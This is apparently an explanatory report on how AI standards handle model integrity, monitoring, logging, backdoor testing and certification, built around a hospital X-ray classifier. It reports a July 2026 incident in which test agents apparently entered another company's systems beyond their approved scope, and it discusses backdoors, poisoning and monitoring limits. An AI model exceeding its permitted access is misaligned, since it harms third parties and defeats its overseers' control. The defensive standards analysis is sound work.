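The operator can also check the model's outputs and actions against an approved list, whatever the cause of a problem. For example, a small separate program could hold back every report on a score between 0.4 and 0.6 that lacks the word "uncertain". If somebody deleted the sentence about uncertain scores from the system prompt, the program would stop the first report that called a borderline X-ray clear. It would also stop a harmless report that used "borderline" instead of "uncertain", so the operator has to write the rules carefully.

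The ISO/IEC Technical Report *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* includes among its measures "supervision with constraints" and mechanisms that detect a fault and switch to another system. At the hospital, the simplest fallback is to put the X-rays back in order of arrival. The radiologists lose the ranking for a few hours, but no patient waits longer than before the hospital bought the classifier.

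Limits matter more for AI agents, models that can take actions such as running programs or sending messages. If the report-writing model could also book follow-up scans, the operator might let it create bookings but block any attempt to cancel one. ETSI's EN 304 223 provides a starting point for listing permitted actions. It requires developers and system operators to give an AI system only the permissions on other systems that it needs for its function, and to assess the risk of each permission.

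An incident in July 2026 shows why monitoring needs to cover a model's actions as well as its inputs. Agents that OpenAI was testing entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The intrusion lasted from 11 to 13 July, and OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). Since no outsider had attacked the agents, a detector that searched their inputs for attacks would have had nothing to find. Checking their actions against the test's approved scope could have raised an alarm as soon as an agent contacted a system outside it. A security standard that covers only attacks by malicious third parties might not require such a check.

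This method is also limited, because a rule can stop only what its author thought of. For example, a report that repeats the poisoned guideline and advises no follow-up would pass rules on format, wording and forbidden actions.

### What the standards require

ETSI has one requirement and three recommendations on monitoring in EN 304 223:

| Provision | Content | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| 5.4.2-1 | System operators log system and user actions, to support compliance, investigations and the repair of vulnerabilities | "Shall" |
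| 5.4.2-2 | System operators analyse the logs for undesired outputs, anomalies, breaches and unexpected behaviour | "Should" |
| 5.4.2-3 | Operators and developers monitor internal states where this helps against threats | "Should" |
| 5.4.2-4 | Operators and developers monitor performance for sudden or gradual changes that could affect security | "Should" |

A hospital that logged every score but never looked at the log would therefore conform. EN 304 223 also requires developers and operators to create, test and maintain an incident management plan, but the plan can start only when someone notices an incident, and 5.4.2 doesn't oblige anyone to look for one. Recommendation 5.4.2-2 covers accidents as well as attacks, because it names data drift alongside data poisoning as a possible cause of unexpected behaviour. It is sensible that monitoring internal states is recommended rather than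 required, because a hospital that uses a model through an interface usually can't see them.

ISO/IEC 42001 has a control on operation and monitoring (A.6.2.6) and one on event logs (A.6.2.8). A company can leave out either control if it justifies the omission, so the compliance company Sprinto overstates the standard when it writes that organisations are required to monitor live systems, detect drift and keep logs ready for audit. An auditor would probably not accept such a justification for a classifier that affects patients' treatment. The published text (ISO/IEC, 2023) has also been under consideration as a European standard since November 2025, with publication planned for January 2028. The catalogue entry for ISO/IEC 5338, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — AI system life cycle processes*, mentions continuous validation and ongoing monitoring for measurable decay, which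 is the closest any of these documents comes to describing drift detection as a routine process.

#### The two logging standards

ISO/IEC 24970 and prEN 18229-1 go into more detail. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) explains how they fit together. ISO and IEC write the technical specification, and CEN-CENELEC's standard connects it to Article 12 of the AI Act, which requires high-risk systems to keep logs. The European draft cites ISO/IEC 24970 as a normative reference, so some or all of that standard's content becomes part of the European requirements. Smith has direct knowledge of the work, as he was named project editor of ISO/IEC 24970 (ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, *Resolutions taken during the 14th SC 42 Plenary*, 2024).

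Neither ISO/IEC 24970 nor prEN 18229-1 was final in June 2026. Smith reported that ISO/IEC 24970 had just reached the final draft stage. A German project page for CEN-CENELEC's version already uses the designation "ISO/IEC 24970:2026", though this may anticipate publication. The comment period for prEN 18229-1 opened on 28 May 2026, more than fifteen months after the due date in CEN's schedule. Its publication is planned for 30 May 2027, which would leave the Commission six months to review and cite the standard before the first high-risk duties apply in December.

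In ISO/IEC 24970, risk determines what to log. ISO/IEC's catalogue entry for the final draft, *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging*, describes the standard as designed for use with a risk management system. VDE, the German electrotechnical association, summarises the triggers for a log entry as operation, automated monitoring and human oversight. In the 2025 draft, automated monitoring included adversarial attacks, unwanted bias, inputs outside the intended domain and model drift. The standard thus connects drift and attack detection to logging, since an alarm from either kind of detector becomes a log entry. None of the headings specifically covers actions beyond approved limits, so an operator would have to identify those through its risk assessment.

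Some of the draft's requirements are less strict than they appear. It recommends that log entries have a timestamp ("should") but requires only that any timestamp be accurate ("shall"). Unless the clause on required information closes this gap, a provider could omit the times and still conform. The hospital could not then tell which X-rays the classifier scored during the three days with the wrong threshold.

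prEN 18229-1 requires an AI system to be able to record events automatically throughout its life cycle. Its definition of traceability is the most interesting part for model integrity. A provider or an authority must be able to reconstruct enough from the logs to verify that the system matched the version placed on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. The first half is close to serving integrity, and the second overlaps with behavioural integrity. For the X-ray classifier, each entry would need at least the version and configuration. If the supplier sells it only for adults, the entry would also need the patient's age group.

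#### Normal behaviour and the time to an alarm

None of the public texts of these standards defines normal behaviour for a model or specifies how quickly an alarm must be raised when the model departs from it.

| Document | What counts as normal | How fast an alarm must come |
|---|---|---|
| EN 304 223 | "Desired outputs", without a definition | No deadline |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | For the company to decide | For the company to decide |
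| ISO/IEC 24970, 2025 draft | "Expected operation", without a definition | Depends on the use case |
| prEN 18229-1 | The version placed on the market and its intended purpose | No deadline in the free sample |

No single limit on error rate or delay would suit every model. An error rate that would be alarming in an X-ray classifier could be excellent in a model that recommends films, and the right delay might be a second for a vehicle and a month for a sales forecast. The ISO/IEC Directives also prevent ISO/IEC 42001 from setting performance levels for products. But an operator can calculate the effect of a delay. The hospital sees about ten patients with collapsed lungs a day. If someone raises the threshold just after a weekly check, about 70 of these patients will pass through the faulty queue before the next check, compared with about ten if the checks are daily.

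A standard could leave the figures to the operator but require it to state the normal range for each quantity it monitors, the longest acceptable time between a departure from that range and an alarm, and who has to respond. An auditor could then check whether these values exist and whether the operator keeps to them. CEN-CENELEC's text of the ISO/IEC 24970 draft does part of this. It requires the technical documentation to justify the criteria for relevant events and to recommend how often to monitor for them. A recommended frequency doesn't limit the delay before an alarm, because an operator could check the log every hour and still take a week to decide that something is wrong.

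Until a standard requires such values, the hospital can put them in its contract. For example, the contract could require the supplier to send an alarm within two hours if fewer than 8 of the last 200 X-rays went to the top of the queue.

### The privacy of patients and staff

The most useful log after an incident contains everything the model received and produced. This includes the classifier's chest X-rays and the report writer's referral letters, which contain names, illnesses and sometimes family circumstances. Storage is no longer much of a constraint, since 200 X-rays a day at one megabyte each come to about 73 gigabytes a year, which fits on a memory card. Operators may therefore be tempted to keep everything, but each additional copy is another that could be stolen.

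Logs may also need to be kept longer so that harm can be investigated. Under CEN's draft, if the harm from an identified hazard is irreversible, the provider has to keep the logs until the harm can be identified and attributed. A patient may not learn for months that a collapsed lung went unnoticed. Deleting logs after 30 days would protect patients' privacy but could destroy evidence that one of them needs.

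The 2025 draft of ISO/IEC 24970 requires organisations to identify their privacy requirements for logs and to justify any resulting constraints in the technical documentation. It also describes de-identification, which means removing the link between data and the person it concerns. Even with names removed, a referral letter that mentions a rare disease and a small town may be enough to identify the patient. Removing all the free text would protect the patient better, but it would also remove any injected instruction that an investigator was looking for.

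A hospital can avoid part of the conflict because the X-rays are already in its patients' records. The log needs only a reference to the image, its hash, the score, the version and the configuration. An investigator with permission can then retrieve the image from the records system and use the hash to check that it is the one the classifier scored. If the supplier runs the classifier, it can keep the same short entries and delete the images after scoring them. It would then have to ask each hospital to search old images for a newly discovered trigger, but that seems a reasonable trade-off for not holding a second archive of X-rays.

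This solution works less well for a general chat service, where the operator's log may be the only copy of what a user wrote. The operator could keep all conversations in full for a few weeks, and after that only those its detector flagged. But this would delete the records of any attacks the detector missed. Keeping a small random sample of the unflagged conversations for longer, under strict access rules, would preserve some chance of finding those attacks.

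Because provision 5.4.2-1 of EN 304 223 covers user actions, the hospital's log may also show how often each radiologist overrides the classifier and how long each one takes per image. A rise in overrides can reveal that the model is getting worse. But a manager could use the same data to rank the radiologists, who might then stop overriding the classifier even when it is wrong, and the hospital would lose one of its best signals of a fault. The hospital can reduce this risk by reporting overrides per scanner and per week, and by allowing access to individual names only during an investigation.

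ETSI requires system operators to explain to end-users how their data will be used, accessed and stored, including whether employees will review it or use it for retraining. In the hospital, the requirement covers the radiologists but not the patients, whose X-rays and letters make up most of the log. The patients have to rely on data protection law and on the hospital.

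## Which requirements can be verified and certified

So far the hospital has had to write most of the checks it wants into its own contract. A standard could cover some of them, but Part 2 of the ISO/IEC Directives, on drafting, allows a requirement only if someone can check objectively whether a company meets it. The ninth edition (ISO/IEC, 2021) appears to be current, since material from Japan's standards bodies (JISC/JSA, 2026) still refers to it.

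The 2021 edition defines a requirement as a statement of "objectively verifiable criteria" that anyone claiming conformance must meet without deviation. Drafters may not use subjective phrases such as "sufficiently strong". They also may not specify a product's stability, reliability or lifetime unless a known test can confirm the claim in a reasonably short time, and a manufacturer's guarantee does not replace such a test.

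### The argument from verifiability

Applied to backdoors, the rule gives a short argument:

1. An ISO/IEC standard may require only what someone can verify.
2. Nobody can at present verify, in general, that a model has no backdoor.
3. An ISO/IEC standard therefore cannot at present require that a model have no backdoor.

The first premise describes what drafters should do, and committees don't always do it. ISO/IEC 24029-2, on the robustness of neural networks, requires attributes that are "clearly defined", which is hardly more objective than "sufficiently strong". But a committee that knowingly wrote an uncheckable requirement would be breaking its own rules, and a national body could object for that reason.

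In the second premise, "verify" has to mean "establish with reasonable confidence", because ISO and IEC clearly accept statistical evidence. If it meant proof beyond doubt, a standard couldn't even require a classifier to find 95% of collapsed lungs, since every test uses a sample of patients. The premise holds because no test gives reasonable confidence. Detectors work on backdoors similar to those they were tested on, and some backdoors are provably undetectable in practice.

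An auditor could fail a model under the requirement "shall have no backdoor" if a tester found a trigger, but could never properly pass it, because failing to find a trigger doesn't show that the model has no backdoor.

A tester can rule out some narrow classes of backdoor. For example, a white square of 8 by 8 pixels can occupy 986,049 positions in an image of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels. Trying every position on 100 X-rays takes about 99 million runs of the classifier, or a little over a day at 1,000 runs per second. A standard could reasonably require that no such square makes the classifier miss a collapsed lung in those 100 images. But an attacker who had read the standard would use a different pattern, and if each of the 64 pixels can have any of 256 shades, there are 256^64 possible patterns at each position.

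### Requiring something else instead

A standard can still require a process, a named test or a published error rate, because an auditor can verify all three.

ISO and IEC prefer performance requirements. Their example is a table, for which a drafter should specify stability and strength instead of four wooden legs. Drafters should usually require tests of the final product rather than set requirements for the manufacturing process. But ISO and IEC accept in their Directives that some fields, such as pressure vessels, need the process to be inspected, presumably because a test of the finished vessel can miss a bad weld. A test of a finished classifier can likewise miss a planted trigger. That seems a good justification for process requirements on training, even in a product standard.

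A named test fits the preference for performance better, but it becomes less useful once attackers know it. They can buy or build the same detector and adjust a backdoor until the detector no longer finds it. A standard could instead require a type of test and let the tester choose the tool in secret, but the results would be harder to compare.

A buyer can use a detector's error rates to judge how far to trust a clean result. For the detector that found 15 of 20 planted backdoors and flagged one of 20 clean copies, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 51% to 91% for the detection rate and up to about 25% for the false alarm rate. A standard could require the supplier to publish these figures without setting acceptable levels. The buyer would then have to decide whether the figures are good enough, which a small hospital may not know how to do.

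The reply works, but a supplier that meets all three requirements can truthfully claim only that it screened the classifier with a detector of known accuracy, not that the classifier has no backdoor.

### What ISO/IEC 24029 does for robustness

The ISO/IEC 24029 series covers methods for assessing robustness, the ability of a neural network to keep performing well when conditions vary. Robustness is a narrower property than the absence of backdoors. Part 1, *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2021), is a Technical Report that surveys the methods.

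#### Proof

ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks — Part 2* (2023) covers formal methods, which use mathematics to prove that a system has a given property. The assessor describes the network as a mathematical function, states the property, and then runs a tool. The tool returns a proof, a counterexample or no conclusion.

For the X-ray classifier, the property might be stability. Suppose an X-ray of a collapsed lung scores 0.83. The classifier is stable for that X-ray if no change of up to 1% in the brightness of each pixel can bring the score below the threshold of 0.6. A stability criterion has to define at least the inputs and outputs it covers and the expected property. An assessor can compare two networks fairly only if they perform the same task and the assessor uses the same inputs and objective for both.

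Tools sometimes give inconclusive results because exact calculation is often too slow, so they work with ranges. Suppose one step of a network computes 2*a* − *b*, where *a* and *b* both equal the brightness of the same pixel, which lies between 0.4 and 0.6. The true result equals that brightness, so it is never below 0.4. A tool that tracks the two ranges separately combines the lowest *a* with the highest *b* and gets a minimum of 2 × 0.4 − 0.6 = 0.2. If the property requires a result above 0.3, the network has the property but the tool can't prove it.

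A standard has to specify how to count inconclusive results. Suppose a verification tool checks a classifier's robustness on 500 X-rays and returns 430 proofs, 20 counterexamples and 50 inconclusive results. If the standard requires a proof, the classifier counts as robust on 86% of the images. If it requires only that the tool find no counterexample, the figure is 96%.

These proofs are also local, meaning that they cover the 500 X-rays and slightly altered versions of them, but not a new patient's X-ray. Global properties cover all possible inputs. They are harder to state for images, where a single pixel has no meaning by itself, than for an aircraft collision avoidance system, where each input is something like a distance or a speed. ISO and IEC also warn that formal methods can be hard to apply to large networks, and describe the attention layers of transformers, the design behind most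 language models, as especially challenging.

For the X-rays tested, a proof of stability rules out any trigger that changes pixels by no more than the permitted 1%. A white square could still act as a trigger, because it changes a few pixels by much more.

#### Statistics

Part 3 covers statistical methods. ISO/IEC's December 2025 draft, *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks — Part 3* (2025), describes several ways to measure robustness. ISO/IEC had registered a final draft by June 2026.

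One method measures how much performance drops when conditions change. If the classifier finds 96% of collapsed lungs on ordinary images and 91% on noisy ones, the drop is 5 percentage points. Another method applies a known disturbance to many inputs and counts the failures. For both methods, the organisation must set a threshold before the assessment, and the system counts as robust if the measured value is below it. The classifier would pass with a threshold of 6 points but fail with one of 4.

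This is probably the clearest example in these standards of a checkable requirement without a fixed pass mark. An auditor can confirm that the supplier set a threshold in advance, justified it and stayed below it. The weakness is that the supplier chooses the threshold. Under the draft, a supplier that sets none at the start of the project must set one during development, taking account of a baseline measurement. It could therefore see how well its classifier performs before setting the threshold.

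The pass rule also compares only the measured failure rate with the threshold. A classifier that has no failures in a test on 20 X-rays meets a threshold of 1%, although its true failure rate could be as high as 14% at 95% confidence. The draft requires representative data, so an assessor could still object that 20 images don't represent the classifier's intended use.

The draft also covers cases like that of the hospital technician who compressed the classifier from four bytes per weight to one. It recommends checking statistically that such a change stays within the thresholds from the original validation. It requires regular checks on data from actual use, more often where the risk is higher.

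ISO and IEC describe some of these statistical methods as "not sound", meaning that they give no guarantee, although they can explore more of the possible inputs than a proof can. The same description fits most tests of behavioural integrity. The 24029 series shows that a committee can standardise such tests if it restricts them to a stated property and set of inputs. It doesn't show that this approach works for backdoors, because a robustness tester knows what disturbance to apply, while someone testing for a backdoor may not know what triggers it.

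### Three sample provisions

ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2026), the second edition of ISO/IEC 17007, gives guidance on drafting documents that assessors can use. It distinguishes requirements for the thing being assessed, methods for an activity such as testing, and rules for the assessment scheme as a whole. The following provisions for the X-ray classifier are illustrations and don't come from any standard:

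- **Result.** Every file of the classifier in service shall have the hash given in the signed manifest of the version that the hospital approved.
- **Test.** Before each release, the supplier shall run a backdoor detector on the classifier, and shall not release it if the suspicion score exceeds a threshold set in advance. An independent tester shall measure the detector's error rates at that threshold on at least 20 clean and 20 backdoored copies, and the supplier shall publish them.
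- **Process.** Radiologists from two separate firms shall label every training X-ray independently, and the supplier shall record who gave each label and how it settled disagreements.

To verify the result, the auditor gets the supplier's public key from the contract, checks the signature and the hospital's approval, and computes the hashes on the hospital's computer. Any competent auditor would reach the same answer. The provision would need to require attestation or a comparison of scores to cover the running model as well as the stored one.

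The auditor checks the dates to confirm that the threshold was set before the test. The auditor then confirms the released file's hash and reruns the detector on that file and on a few of the 40 copies. The results should roughly match the published error rates. But the auditor can't tell whether the 20 planted backdoors resemble those a real attacker would choose, so the provision should also require the supplier to describe the planted ones.

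To check the process, the auditor draws 200 of the 200,000 X-rays at random and asks for both sets of labels. If the supplier had skipped the second label on 2% of the images, the sample would contain at least one such image about 98% of the time. The auditor should also ask the firms how they work, because the records would still look complete if one firm had copied the other's labels. Even if the supplier followed the process, its model could still contain a backdoor from the public model it started from.

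Only the first provision directly requires a form of integrity. The other two require evidence about behavioural and training integrity. A supplier could meet both of these and still sell a poisoned classifier.

### What different certificates cover

Conformity assessment can take the form of a self-declaration, a customer's audit or a certificate from an independent body. ISO and IEC write standards but don't certify conformity to them. Certification bodies issue the certificates, and in most countries an accreditation body checks that those bodies are competent.

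A certificate for ISO/IEC 27001 or ISO/IEC 42001 covers an organisation's management system. The auditor reviews policies, risk assessments and records, interviews staff, and samples the work. The certificate normally lasts three years, with smaller audits in between. The auditor may examine a classifier's test report as evidence that the organisation follows its procedures, but the certificate doesn't cover the classifier.

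ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets requirements for the bodies that certify companies to ISO/IEC 42001. These include requirements for auditors' competence, which should make auditors less likely to accept a poor risk assessment out of ignorance of machine learning. Even with these requirements, the audit does not test the models themselves.

#### Common Criteria

ISO/IEC 15408, known as the Common Criteria, is the main international standard for evaluating the security of IT products. The supplier writes a "security target" that identifies the product, the threats and the security functions it claims. A licensed laboratory checks the product against this document and tries to break the product's security, and a certification body issues the certificate. The seven standard evaluation levels reflect how thorough the examination is, so a product with few security functions can still reach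 a high level.

This suits file and serving integrity quite well. The security target could state that the serving software does not load weights without a valid signature and that it records every change to the threshold. The laboratory would then try to bypass both controls. The certificate would apply to a specific version in a specific configuration.

Common Criteria is less suitable for behavioural integrity. The supplier could leave poisoning out of the security target, and the hospital might not notice unless it read the document. Groups of buyers can prevent this by writing a "protection profile", a shared set of requirements for a type of product. Hospitals could write one for diagnostic classifiers, but evaluators would still face the problem of verifying that backdoors are absent. Evaluations often take months, which is tolerable for a classifier that changes once a year but not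 for a language model that changes every few weeks.

#### TS 104 216

In early 2026, ETSI was still developing TS 104 216, its method for assessing conformance with EN 304 223, but its earlier work on consumer devices gives some idea of what to expect. Future of Privacy Forum's *ETSI’s consumer IoT cybersecurity ‘conformance assessments’* describes TS 103 701, which manufacturers and testers can use to assess devices against ETSI's baseline requirements. Germany's federal cybersecurity office said TS 103 701 made test results comparable.

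The same approach would work for many provisions of EN 304 223. For instance, an assessor could check that a developer publishes hashes by downloading a component and computing its hash. The approach would be much harder to apply to the provision that systems withstand adversarial attacks, which an ISO committee should have rejected as unverifiable. TS 104 216 could make that provision checkable by naming attacks and setting limits. It could choose the attacks from ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); Security Testing of AI*, which covers more than a dozen techniques, including some for testers who know nothing about the model's internals. That document also covers criteria for judging whether a set of tests is adequate.

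The certificates also differ in what happens when the supplier replaces version 1 of the classifier with version 2:

| Scheme | What the assessor examines | Effect of releasing version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 27001 | The security management system | The certificate stays valid |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | The AI management system | The certificate stays valid |
| ISO/IEC 15408 | One version of a product | Version 2 needs its own assessment or an approved extension |
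| EN 304 223 with TS 104 216 | Depends on the finished method | Depends on the finished method |

### Acceptance criteria in prEN 18282

Subclause 11.9 of the draft European standard prEN 18282 covers acceptance criteria, and could define which test results are good enough for Article 15(5) of the AI Act. The table of contents lists it on the same page as the subclauses on testing for model exploitation and on red teaming, and the next clause starts on that page too. This leaves too little space for separate pass marks for poisoning, evasion and confidentiality attacks in every type of AI system. Providers will most likely set and justify their own criteria, much as in the draft on statistical robustness.

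The draft allows alternative measures if they are justified, which is looser than a similar rule in the ISO/IEC Directives. Where a standard has to name a material, the Directives allow an alternative only if it is "proved to be equally suitable". CEN-CENELEC ask only for a justification. An auditor can verify that the justification exists, and perhaps that its facts are correct, but can't check objectively whether it is good enough.

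Suppose the supplier of the X-ray classifier says it can't afford to have two firms label every image, so it has one firm label everything and a second check 5%. If the first firm mislabels 200 images, the second will see about 10 of them on average. Stricter wording would require the supplier to estimate how many poisoned labels each method would miss. The auditor could then compare the two estimates instead of judging the supplier's explanation.

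CEN-CENELEC openly state as a principle that the document does not guarantee protection against all possible attacks. But a presumption of conformity would give the hospital less assurance if it were based mainly on the supplier's own explanations.

### False assurance

Critics of certification argue that a certificate can make buyers feel safer than they are. A well-known example from medicine is Poly Implant Prothèse, a French company that filled breast implants with industrial silicone instead of the medical material it had declared. The German certification company TÜV Rheinland had approved its quality system, and the implants were sold for years before French inspectors uncovered the fraud in 2010. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice held that a certification body in this role has no general duty to examine devices or make unannounced visits, although it must act on signs that a device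 may not comply. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate also covers a management system, so a hospital that treated it as evidence about a classifier would be making the same mistake as someone who treated TÜV Rheinland's approval as evidence about the silicone.

Certificates can also attract untrustworthy companies. Benjamin Edelman's *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (2011) compared websites that had a privacy seal with those that didn't. Sites with the best-known seal, TRUSTe, were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without it. An untrustworthy company has more to gain from a seal, and TRUSTe's checks weren't strict enough to keep such companies out. Sites with a competing seal, which had somewhat stricter requirements, were slightly more trustworthy than those without it. An ISO/IEC 27001 audit is much more thorough than a website seal's checks, so the result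 may not apply to it. Evidence on ISO/IEC 27001 itself is harder to interpret, because much of the research measures profits or share prices instead of security breaches, and certified companies differ from others in size and industry.

The case for certificates is mostly practical. If 500 hospitals each had to audit the supplier, most couldn't do it well. One competent audit would be cheaper than 500 and probably better. Britain's AI Standards Hub expects EN 304 223 to make it easier for organisations to produce evidence for audits and due diligence. An audit also forces a company to keep records it might otherwise neglect, and those records help an investigator even if the certificate proved nothing.

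How auditors are chosen and paid can affect how truthfully they report. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran an experiment with pollution audits of industrial plants in Gujarat, India. Normally, each plant chose and paid its own auditor, and auditors tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the real figures were higher. For a random group of plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a common fund and checked their work with repeat measurements. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the plants reduced their pollution. Suppliers seeking an ISO/IEC 27001 or 42001 certificate also choose and pay their certification body, which creates a similar conflict of interest, although accreditation provides some supervision.

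People do take false assurance from certificates, but on balance that isn't a good reason to abolish them. A management system certificate is reasonable evidence that a supplier controls access to its weights and keeps records of its data. It misleads when the supplier's brochure presents it as evidence about a model. For claims about the model, the hospital should ask for a report from a tester the supplier didn't choose, giving the hash of the tested file, the test, its error rates and the date. The British edition of a CEN-CENELEC report on AI conformity assessment warns that compliance "cannot confer immunity from legal obligations", and many brochures could usefully include the same warning.

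## How an ISO standard is made and how model integrity could enter one

Suppose an engineer at the hospital is tired of negotiating the same clause with every supplier. She wants an ISO standard to require anyone who runs a model to check its files against a signed manifest before loading them. An auditor could easily verify this, so the drafting rules would allow the requirement. But she can't propose a standard to ISO herself, and a new International Standard usually takes three or four years. Other routes are faster, but they either produce a document with less standing or leave her less control over the wording.

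### From proposal to publication

The 2026 edition of the Directives replaced the separate supplement for JTC 1, so SC 27 and SC 42 now follow the same procedures as every other committee. A proposal for a new standard can come from a national body, the committee's secretariat, another committee, the central management of ISO or IEC, or an organisation in "category A liaison", which takes part in the committee's work without a vote. The engineer's best option is to persuade her national body to propose one.

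The proposer has to justify the project, name a project leader and supply at least an outline of the text. If the idea isn't ready, the committee can register it as a preliminary work item and study it for up to 24 months. The engineer's national body could use that time to find out whether hospitals in other countries want the same requirement.

| Stage | Text | What it takes to move on | Usual time for votes or comments |
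|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal | Outline or first draft | Two-thirds of participating countries voting, and five that approve and name experts | 12 weeks, or 8 if the chair shortens it |
| Preparatory | Working draft | Consensus in the working group | No fixed period |
| Committee | Committee draft | Consensus among participating countries, as judged by the chair | 8 weeks of comments, at most 16 |
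| Enquiry | Draft International Standard | Two-thirds of participating countries voting, and no more than a quarter of all votes against | 12 weeks |
| Approval | Final draft | The same as for the enquiry | 6 weeks |
| Publication | International Standard | Correction of obvious errors | Up to 6 weeks |

Participating countries commit to voting and contributing to the work, while observers receive the documents and can comment. All national bodies, including those with no role in the committee, can vote on the enquiry and final drafts. Because SC 27 has 55 participating countries, it needs five countries with experts to start a project, while a committee with 16 or fewer needs four.

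ISO and IEC define consensus as general agreement without sustained opposition to substantial issues from an important part of the interests concerned, so it doesn't require unanimity. If experts from model suppliers opposed the engineer's requirement at every meeting, the committee's leaders would have to hear them and try in good faith to resolve the objection, but could still go ahead if that failed. A country that disagrees can appeal within eight weeks, but an appeal against a draft has to raise a question of principle or show that the text could damage the reputation of ISO or IEC.

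The periods in the table add up to 44 weeks, so most of a three-year project goes into writing and revising. The committee has to respond to every comment on the committee draft and the enquiry draft, and it can change the technical content after either, but not once the final draft is approved. Comments sent with the final vote wait until the next review, so the engineer needs to submit her wording by the enquiry.

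ISO and IEC have also applied a stricter time limit since 5 October 2026. They automatically cancel a project that hasn't reached the approval stage within 36 months, or the enquiry stage six months before that. A committee can get one extension of up to 12 months for an International Standard. Time spent comparing test results between laboratories doesn't count towards the limit. This exception would be useful for a standard on backdoor detectors, because several laboratories would have to run the same test on the same models to show that it gives consistent results.

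#### A majority that isn't enough

Suppose SC 27 puts the engineer's standard to the enquiry vote. Of the 55 participating countries, 30 vote in favour, 12 vote against and the rest abstain. Abstentions don't count, so 71% of the participating countries' votes are in favour, which is more than the required two-thirds. Eight other countries also vote, seven for and one against, bringing the total to 37 for and 13 against. The draft fails because 13 is 26% of the 50 votes counted, and no more than a quarter can be negative.

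A vote against the draft counts only if the country gives technical reasons. If one of the 13 countries that voted against it had given none, its vote would not count, leaving 12 negative votes out of 49, or 24.5%, and the draft would pass.

The one-quarter limit on negative votes is usually harder to meet than the two-thirds rule. When only participating countries vote, a draft with exactly two-thirds support fails because one-third of the votes are against it, so it needs at least 75% support. The two-thirds rule matters only if the other countries support a draft more than the participating countries do.

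After a failed enquiry vote, the chair can send out a revised draft for another eight weeks of voting, return the draft to the committee stage, or propose the text as a Technical Specification. A Technical Specification needs approval from only two-thirds of the participating countries that vote, so the 30 countries that supported the engineer's draft would have been enough.

Projects can also fail at the start because too few countries name experts. If 38 of 42 countries approve a proposal but only four of the 38 name experts, the work doesn't begin. The proposer then has two weeks to ask for an extra four-week ballot to find a fifth country that will.

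### Two standards from the same month

In April 2025, ETSI published the Technical Specification that became EN 304 223, and ISO and IEC sent out the enquiry draft of ISO/IEC 27090. EN 304 223 appeared as a European Standard in December 2025, and ISO/IEC 27090 followed in October 2026.

Work on ISO/IEC 27090 began in 2022, according to IsecT. The comment period on the committee draft closed on 21 March 2024, according to ISO/IEC. BSI, the British national body, published the next version, the enquiry draft, for comment on 16 April 2025 as *Draft ISO/IEC 27090* (2025). The German public could comment until 9 July, and the international ballot closed on 10 July. The final draft is dated June 2026 in DIN's catalogue, four months before publication.

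The longest avoidable delay seems to have come after the enquiry. Under the 2026 rules, the secretariat has 16 weeks to prepare the final text, the central offices have 12 weeks to distribute it, the vote lasts six weeks and publication takes up to six more. If SC 27 had taken exactly that long, ISO/IEC 27090 would have appeared in mid-April 2026, six months earlier than it did. A project registered in mid-2022 that reached its final draft in June 2026 would also have used up the new 36-month limit and the full extension.

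After the ballot, the scope in ISO/IEC's entry for the enquiry draft had already narrowed from "failures" to "compromises", with no reason given. Anyone who wanted the standard to cover accidental failures had to argue for that by July 2025.

EN 304 223 took eight months to go from Technical Specification to European Standard, but most of the drafting came earlier, when ETSI worked from the British code of practice to agree on the specification. SC 27, by contrast, had to agree on a list of attacks and describe each one. The comparison still suggests that a committee can move quickly when someone brings it a nearly finished text.

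To save time, CEN and CENELEC decided in October 2025 that certain delayed AI standards could go straight to publication after a successful enquiry, without the formal vote that normally follows. ISO and IEC already allow this if the enquiry leads to no technical changes. Skipping the vote can save several months, since distributing and voting on an ISO/IEC final draft can take up to 18 weeks. But if a committee rewrites a draft in response to comments and then skips the formal vote, the countries never vote on the text they will have to adopt. This is a real drawback for a standard that could give companies a presumption of conformity with a law.

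### Routes for model integrity

The times below are estimates based on the voting periods and the history of ISO/IEC 27090. They start from the committee's decision to go ahead or, for a new document, from the proposal.

| Route | Votes | Likely time |
|---|---|---|
| Revise ISO/IEC 27090 | Committee decision, with two-thirds if the scope widens; then enquiry and final votes | 2 to 3 years |
| Write a new International Standard | Proposal, enquiry and final votes | 3 to 4 years |
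| Write a Technical Specification | Proposal vote, then two-thirds in one eight-week ballot | 1½ to 2½ years |
| Adopt an outside specification as an International Standard | Two-thirds in a four-week ballot, then the enquiry vote | 6 to 12 months |
| Publish an outside specification as a Publicly Available Specification | Simple majority in one eight-week ballot | 4 to 8 months |
| Add fields to ISO/IEC 25623 | Enquiry and final votes | Publication in 2028 |

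#### Revising ISO/IEC 27090

SC 27 can decide to revise ISO/IEC 27090 at any time, and has to review it by the end of 2031. Every published standard now has a stability date, until which the committee expects to leave it unchanged. For a first edition, this date can be at most five years away. Before then, the committee decides whether to confirm, revise, amend or withdraw the standard. ISO introduces this system in May 2027 to replace its systematic reviews.

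An amendment would be simpler than a full revision because only the amended part is open for comment. SC 27 could add a page on signed manifests without reopening the debate about failures and compromises. But ISO/IEC 27090 gives guidance, so the amendment would naturally be worded as advice that operators "should" verify a manifest. Turning the document into a set of requirements would change its purpose and probably need the two-thirds vote for a wider scope. The amendment would give the engineer good advice in an established document, but no requirement that a supplier could fail in an audit.

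#### A new standard or a Technical Specification

A new standard could use "shall" from the start, but a committee would also have to take it on. SC 27 has the experts on signatures and attestation, and SC 42 has those on training and testing models. The Directives allow a joint working group, in which case each national body consults its committees on both subjects and agrees on one position. A joint group seems right for a standard on serving integrity, because defining the approved configuration requires both kinds of expertise.

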